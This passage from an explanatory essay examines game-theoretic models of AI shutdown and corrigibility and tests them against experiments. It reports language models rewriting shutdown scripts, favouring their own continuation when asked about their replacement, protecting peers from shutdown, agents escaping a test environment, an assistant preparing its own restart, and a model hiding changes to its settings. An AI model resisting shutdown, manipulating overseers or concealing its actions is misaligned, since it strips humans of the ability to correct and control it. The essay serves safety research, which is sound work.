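In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) use incomplete preferences for a different purpose, to model a human who can't rank some options. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, without letting people say that they can't compare them. Someone who has to choose anyway may choose differently the next time. An AI that assumes she can rank everything will treat this inconsistency as irrationality, which gives it less reason to defer to her. The remedy is to let her say that she can't choose and to build models that can represent incomparable options.

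For shutdown, they first assume that the human's preferences about the instruction are independent of her preferences about the task. The AI then adds the value of following the instruction to the value of the task, so a large enough task value can outweigh the value of obeying. If obeying is worth 100, a parcel robot with 10 at stake obeys, but a robot with 1,000 at stake doesn't.

Benavoli and colleagues propose that whether shutdown is good should depend on what the human has just said, and that obeying her should have *lexical priority*. The AI compares options first by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. Such preferences are called *non-Archimedean* because no amount of one good, here task value, can outweigh the other. Nayebi's weights approximate this with finite numbers, which works only because he limits the task reward.

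Giving obedience absolute priority becomes a problem when obedience is uncertain. If sorting parcels creates a one-in-a-billion chance that the robot misses an instruction, and standing still doesn't, the robot will stand still forever. Soares and colleagues had raised a similar worry in 2015, that an AI that preserves its shutdown behaviour at all costs could use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it would shut down.

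Applying the priority only after the human has given an instruction avoids that problem, but the rest of the AI's objective still governs what it does before then. A robot with a fixed goal could mislead the person so that she never gives the instruction, without disobeying anything. Benavoli and colleagues can answer that their robot has less reason to mislead her because it serves her own preferences. But the robot must then have learned those preferences correctly, and they concede that it is hard to learn from preference data how the preferences depend on her instruction.

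### The objectives compared

Most of these objectives deal better with blocking than with manipulation. They remove the reward for avoiding shutdown, but an AI may also mislead people because doing so helps with the task, and several of the objectives leave that motive. A modeller should therefore include at least one manipulative action that makes the task easier and one that affects only the chance of a correction.

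| Objective | Does blocking pay? | Does manipulation pay? | Does delay pay? | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | No | Yes, if it links a press to bad news or helps the task | No, if the compensation is recalculated at every step | No reason to make helpers obey shutdown |
| Attainable utility preservation, with lookahead | Penalised if doing nothing would soon lead to shutdown | Penalised in the same cases | Penalised in the same cases | High weights stop the AI from finishing tasks |
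| Corrigibility transformation | No, for designated channels | Only if it helps the task | No | The AI must care only about its immediate score |
| Five ranked objectives | No, in one round | Lies don't pay, but selective truth can | Excluded only if the AI hardly values later rounds | The human has to approve every action |
| No preference between runs of different lengths | No, if tampering has a cost | Only if it helps with runs of the same length | No | Wasted effort on very unlikely runs |
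| Lexical priority for the instruction | No, once the human has given it | Depends on the rest of the objective | Depends on the rest of the objective | Tiny risks of disobedience can outweigh all useful work |

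## Checking a model against simulations and deployed systems

A modeller can test whether a correction game describes anything real by varying its assumptions, replacing the optimal players with learning ones, and comparing its numbers with observations of actual systems. The comparison is the hardest part, because few experiments measure the quantities in the games.

### Varying the assumptions

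The first parcel robot disables its button when the chance of a press multiplied by the reward at stake exceeds the cost of disabling it. In the original example, the product is 0.3 × 10 = 3 and the cost is 1. If the modeller changes only one of these numbers, the robot still disables the button unless the chance of a press falls below 0.1, the reward falls below about 3.3 or the cost rises above 3. A modeller who knows only that operators press between 5 and 50 per cent of the time therefore can't predict what the robot will do. A range of 20 to 50 per cent would be precise enough to predict that it disables the button.

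Changing one number at a time can miss the effects of combined changes, so it is worth varying the most influential numbers in pairs as well. For example, the robot still disables the button if the chance of a press drops to 0.15 (1.5 against 1) or if the cost rises to 2 (3 against 2), but it leaves the button alone if both happen (1.5 against 2).

The model's rules need the same treatment, although they are easier to overlook because they aren't numbers. Saklakov's short-sighted AI stayed under human control only because it would have earned nothing during the step in which it escaped, and changing that rule reversed the result.

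### Replacing optimal players with learning ones

Solving a game gives the AI's best policy, but a learning AI may never find it. Suppose that disabling the button takes four moves in the right order, with four options at each move. A robot that acts at random has a 1 in 256 chance of disabling the button in any one run. The chance that it has done so at least once is about 32 per cent after 100 runs and 98 per cent after 1,000. A simulation that ended after 100 runs would usually show a robot that leaves the button alone because it hasn't discovered how to disable it. To check for this, the modeller can start training from a policy that disables the button and see whether the robot stops doing so.

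Q-learning and Sarsa made opposite choices in Orseau and Armstrong's two-state environment, so a result from one algorithm may be specific to it. Learners did reach the intended behaviour in the experiments on the Oversight Game and on Hudson's transformed goal, but the experimenters had written the rewards. Nobody has written a reward function that describes everything a deployed language model does, so researchers have to infer its goal from experiments.

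### Shutdown experiments on language models

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported the best-known experiment in 2025. A language model works through a list of maths problems on a simulated computer, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it sees a warning that the next use of the command will run a shutdown script. The model can let the script run and leave its task unfinished, or interfere, for example by rewriting the script. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable of the thirteen models tested (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when nobody had asked them to allow the shutdown.

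Other groups have since run versions of the test. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes a one-week replication on OpenAI's o4-mini. The most recent test, by the Chinese safety organisation Fangcun AI, used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the Polish newspaper report Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań* gives its results. The rates of interference depend heavily on the wording:

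| Model | Only warned | Asked to allow shutdown | Asked in clearer or stronger terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88–95% | 0% | – |
| o3 | 88–95% | 2% | – |
| Grok 4 | 88–95% | 72% | 67%, then 2% |
| o4-mini | – | 15% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39% | 2.56% | – |

The researchers first added an instruction telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task, but this barely reduced the model's resistance. When they then told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction, the rate of resistance fell to 2 per cent.

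Benavoli and colleagues also note that most models resisted more often when the request was in the system prompt. A developer would expect the opposite, because the system prompt contains standing instructions that are meant to outrank a user's messages. The o4-mini replication put the request there. Its 15 per cent rate came from 100 runs, so the true rate could be from about 8 to 22 per cent. Similarly, zero cases in 100 runs could still mean a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

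Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that the models were unsure which instruction took priority. When the team told three models that shutdown did, and that they could comply by calling for the next task, the resistance disappeared. It did not return when the team told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which is when a drive to survive should be strongest. In another control, the shutdown came only after the models had submitted their answers, and all the models complied.

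Neither team explains the behaviour by a general drive to survive. They disagree more about how worrying it is than about its cause. The parcel robot disables its button without any drive to survive, so a language model that rewrites a script to finish its maths problems fits the simplest correction game. The game's assumption of a fixed goal doesn't fit, because adding one sentence can change the model's behaviour almost completely. The DeepMind team seems to have the better explanation of this experiment. But its remedy requires operators to think of the right sentence in advance, and Grok 4 still interfered two times in three after a request that most people would consider clear.

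A modeller can turn these rates into payoffs. A strict maximiser would always interfere or never interfere in a given situation, so a rate of 39 per cent has to be modelled with a noisy chooser, like the error-prone human in the off-switch game. Under that game's formula, where β measures the noise, interfering was worth about 0.4β less than complying when DeepSeek's model had only the warning, and 3.6β less once it had the request, so the request added about 3.2β to the value of complying. For Grok 4, replacing the ordinary request with the strongest one added about 4.8β. The experiments don't reveal β, but the calculation suggests a test. If the values of obeying and of the task simply add up, raising the value of the unfinished task by 3.2β should return the DeepSeek rate to 39 per cent, whereas if obedience has lexical priority, no increase in the task's value should have that effect.

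### Changing who faces shutdown

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, changed a language model's role and kept the facts the same. Each of their 1,000 scenarios compares the test scores of a deployed AI and a slightly better candidate to replace it. The model decides whether to replace the deployed AI, once in the role of that AI and once in the role of the candidate. Its *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which it recommends keeping the deployed AI when it plays that AI and replacing it when it plays the candidate.

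The rates for 23 models ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4. A model that answered at random would score 25 per cent, but it would also vote against itself in both roles 25 per cent of the time, and Migliarini and colleagues report that this hardly ever happened. The bias was strongest when the candidate was less than 2 percentage points better. In those cases, models in the deployed role cited switching costs that nobody had mentioned, but dismissed the same costs when they were the candidate. Models that reasoned at length before answering had lower rates. One pair built on the same base model scored 76.6 per cent without extended reasoning and 33.2 per cent with it.

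These models gave advice and had no button to disable, so the result bears on the assumption that a human can rely on what an AI tells her about its own replacement. The result doesn't distinguish self-preservation from playing an assigned role, since a model told that it is the candidate may argue the candidate's case as a lawyer would. GPT-5.1 scored 20.3 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 61.3 per cent, so one version's score can't be assumed to hold for the next.

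A good control can change how a result is interpreted. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that models sometimes protected another model from shutdown, including by changing system settings, at rates of up to 99 per cent. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* replicated the main findings, then replaced the other model with a human employee who might be fired, and found no significant difference in the rates. A modeller who had explained the first result by adding a reward for keeping other AIs running would not have predicted the second.

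Tests on physical machines are still small. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog and could see a person press a large shutdown button. The model acted to prevent the shutdown in 52 of 100 simulated trials and 3 of 10 physical ones. The physical result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so we can't tell whether the model resists less often on a physical robot than in simulation.

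### Measuring influence on people

The persuasion games require an estimate of how much an AI can change the chance that a person intervenes. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI outperformed debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

This supports the assumption that an AI's words can influence people, but a ratio alone is not enough to set the parameter. The parcel robot loses 0.5 by misleading the person beside it, so it gains overall only if doing so lowers the chance of a press by more than 5 percentage points. If a skilled human could lower that chance by 2 points, tripling the effect would give 6 and the robot would mislead her, but a starting effect of 1 point would give only 3, too little for the robot to gain. A trained operator who can check a log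 may also be harder to influence than a member of the public deciding whether to donate.

A measure of success also does not distinguish persuasion from manipulation. An experiment designed for a correction game would give the participants different interests, let the AI argue against shutdown, and check whether those who ought to stop it still do. This would be Turner's shoe test with human participants, and it would measure the corrections that people should have made but didn't, which is the relevant loss in the model.

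### Delays and missing stops

In most correction games, the person who sees the problem is also the person who can correct the AI. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July and OpenAI's finding that its own agents were probably responsible to 20 July, a week after the attack ended. (Perez gives four days, apparently counting from Hugging Face's public disclosure on 16 July.)

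During that week, one company knew about the intrusion and another controlled the agents. A model of such a case needs two humans, with a delay before the first one's knowledge reaches the second. This delay matters more when control can be lost quickly. If an AI had a 1 per cent chance each day of disabling its controls, there would be a 93 per cent chance that they still worked after seven days. At 10 per cent a day, that chance would be 48 per cent. The delay at Hugging Face was the time people took to identify a source, and does not show an AI resisting shutdown. It is also a single case, and incidents that nobody has traced yet have no recorded delay.

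Another common assumption is that someone is present with a working stop button. Perez had two language models classify reports of harm involving AI, and found no stop in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept. Where a stop had been possible but didn't happen, what was missing was mostly the technical capacity to stop the system in agentic cases, and mostly the authority to do so in cases of informational, economic and societal harm. The 80 per cent probably overstates how rarely people intervene, because a stop that prevents the harm leaves no incident to report. But it suggests that when people are unlikely to press the button, the reason may have nothing to do with the AI's influence. Ordinary stop buttons can go unused too. In February 2026, riders in an American station walked past a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee pressed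 the stop button.

Real stops are also less precise and less final than those in the games. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It had restored access worldwide by 1 July. A game in which shutdown is a terminal state leaves out the decision to switch the system back on and any influence the AI might have on it.

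An episode inside OpenAI bears on the same assumption. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), reported that an AI assistant read in a workplace chat that an update would shut down its instance. The assistant considered setting up an outside job to restart itself, but dropped the idea. It saved handover notes, warned the researcher it worked for and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new environment. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said this was not yet misalignment, but a model that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents worse. The Russian business outlet Инк points out that the account comes from OpenAI and that nobody has checked it independently.

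The assistant prepared for shutdown rather than resisting or simply stopping, and few correction games include that move. A modeller could add it and let the human see some kinds of preparation but not others. In some trials of the same test, DeepSeek's model changed the computer's settings to get round a restriction and then restored them, so an inspection at the end could have missed the change. The earlier calculation of the best day to look assumed that a sign of trouble stays visible once it has appeared. If an AI can remove the sign, looking later may reveal less.

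### The premises that catastrophe requires

Even if a correction game passes these checks and its AI still resists, much more is needed to show that such resistance would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Thorstad examines several arguments for that conclusion and finds a premise missing from each.

The oldest argument is that staying on helps an AI achieve almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an AI may have several goals, and what helps one may harm the whole set. Disabling the button is worth 9 to the parcel robot, and leaving it alone is worth 7. If the robot also scored defying a person at −3, disabling the button would be worth only 6, so the robot would leave it alone. A catastrophe would also badly set back many goals, which gives an AI that holds them a reason to stop before causing one. The strongest reply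 combines two earlier results. Clark showed that an AI devoted to human welfare can still gain by weakening the human override, and Carey's AI ignored a shutdown order because its reward function contained an error. An AI with good goals could therefore weaken the controls that would have stopped it, then cause a catastrophe it failed to foresee. Good goals are not sufficient protection, but anyone who makes this argument still has to show that such errors are likely in the cases that matter most.

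Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless developers act, but he doubts the experiments show that they would do so when the result would be catastrophic. The experiments used a single maths task that involved no serious harm. The resistance that survived a clear request came largely from Grok 4, and the strongest instruction cut even that to 2 per cent. Defenders of the evidence can answer that nobody can run the experiment with a real catastrophe, so harmless tasks will always supply most of the data, and that without a request, the three most capable models resisted the most. Both points are fair and justify more experiments as models grow more capable, but they don't show that models would still resist an urgent, well-justified request, which is the case Thorstad is asking about.

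In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar made a more mathematical argument by extending Turner's method of counting reward functions to trained agents. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the situations met in training. They then consider a new situation in which the agent can shut down or move to states that it can keep returning to. Turner's swapping argument still applies if the agent is patient. If shutting down was best, it no longer is after the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for one of those states. With n such states, the chance that the agent shuts down is at most about 1/(n + 1).

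Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. A system that has learned not to steal one kind of snake will probably not steal another kind, even one it has never seen, because it has learned something about theft. Suppose training makes each reward function that favours shutdown k times as likely as each of its swapped versions. The limit then becomes k/(k + n). With ten states, it is 9 per cent if k is 1 and 90 per cent if k is 90. Thorstad's objection succeeds against the theorem because k depends on how training generalises, which the theorem doesn't determine. He also accepts that developers should include more shutdown requests in training. A lack of them would be a reason to expect a lower k.

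His last complaint is that some remedies give up too much performance, a loss known as a *safety tax*. His example is a method by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others for training the kind of agent Thornley proposed, which is neutral between runs of different lengths. The method trains the agent to choose a length at random. Suppose an agent in a small grid can collect one coin in a run of two steps, or press a button that extends the run to five steps and collect two coins. An agent that maximises coins always extends the run and gets 2, while a neutral agent averages 1.5. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the averages would be 100 and 50.5. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness by comparing each run only with the best possible run of the same length, so both agents get the maximum score. They acknowledge that this measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

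The size of the tax depends on who decides how long the AI runs. If people want the 100 coins, they can extend the run themselves, and the neutral agent will then use the extra steps well. Other remedies may sacrifice less performance. Hudson's transformed goal, for example, leaves performance unchanged until somebody requests an update. Whether a tax is worth accepting depends on how much risk it removes. If a remedy gives up 25 out of 100 units of value and a failure that nobody could stop would lose 10,000, the remedy is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that failure by more than 0.25 percentage points. Thorstad's other arguments support using a lower estimate of the risk, but they don't provide a number.

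### A checklist for a new model

1. List the AI's possible actions and look for missing ones, such as declining a task, delaying a request, telling selective truths or preparing to be restarted.
2. Check whether a press stops the AI or only asks it to stop, and whether the model records the two separately.
3. Find the values at which the AI's choice changes, and ask whether anyone has measured where real systems fall.
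4. Give the AI a false belief that it is sure of, and see whether the human can still correct it.
5. Let the human be tired, late or without the authority to act. If the result needs her to be none of these, it is a result about an ideal overseer.
6. Compare her payoff with what she would get if the AI told her everything relevant.
7. If the AI learned its policy in a simulation, find out whether it ever tried tampering during training.
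8. In an experiment on a language model, read the exact instructions, count the runs, and look for a control in which nobody faces shutdown.
9. When the modeller draws a conclusion about real systems, write down the premise that connects them to the game and look for the evidence behind it.
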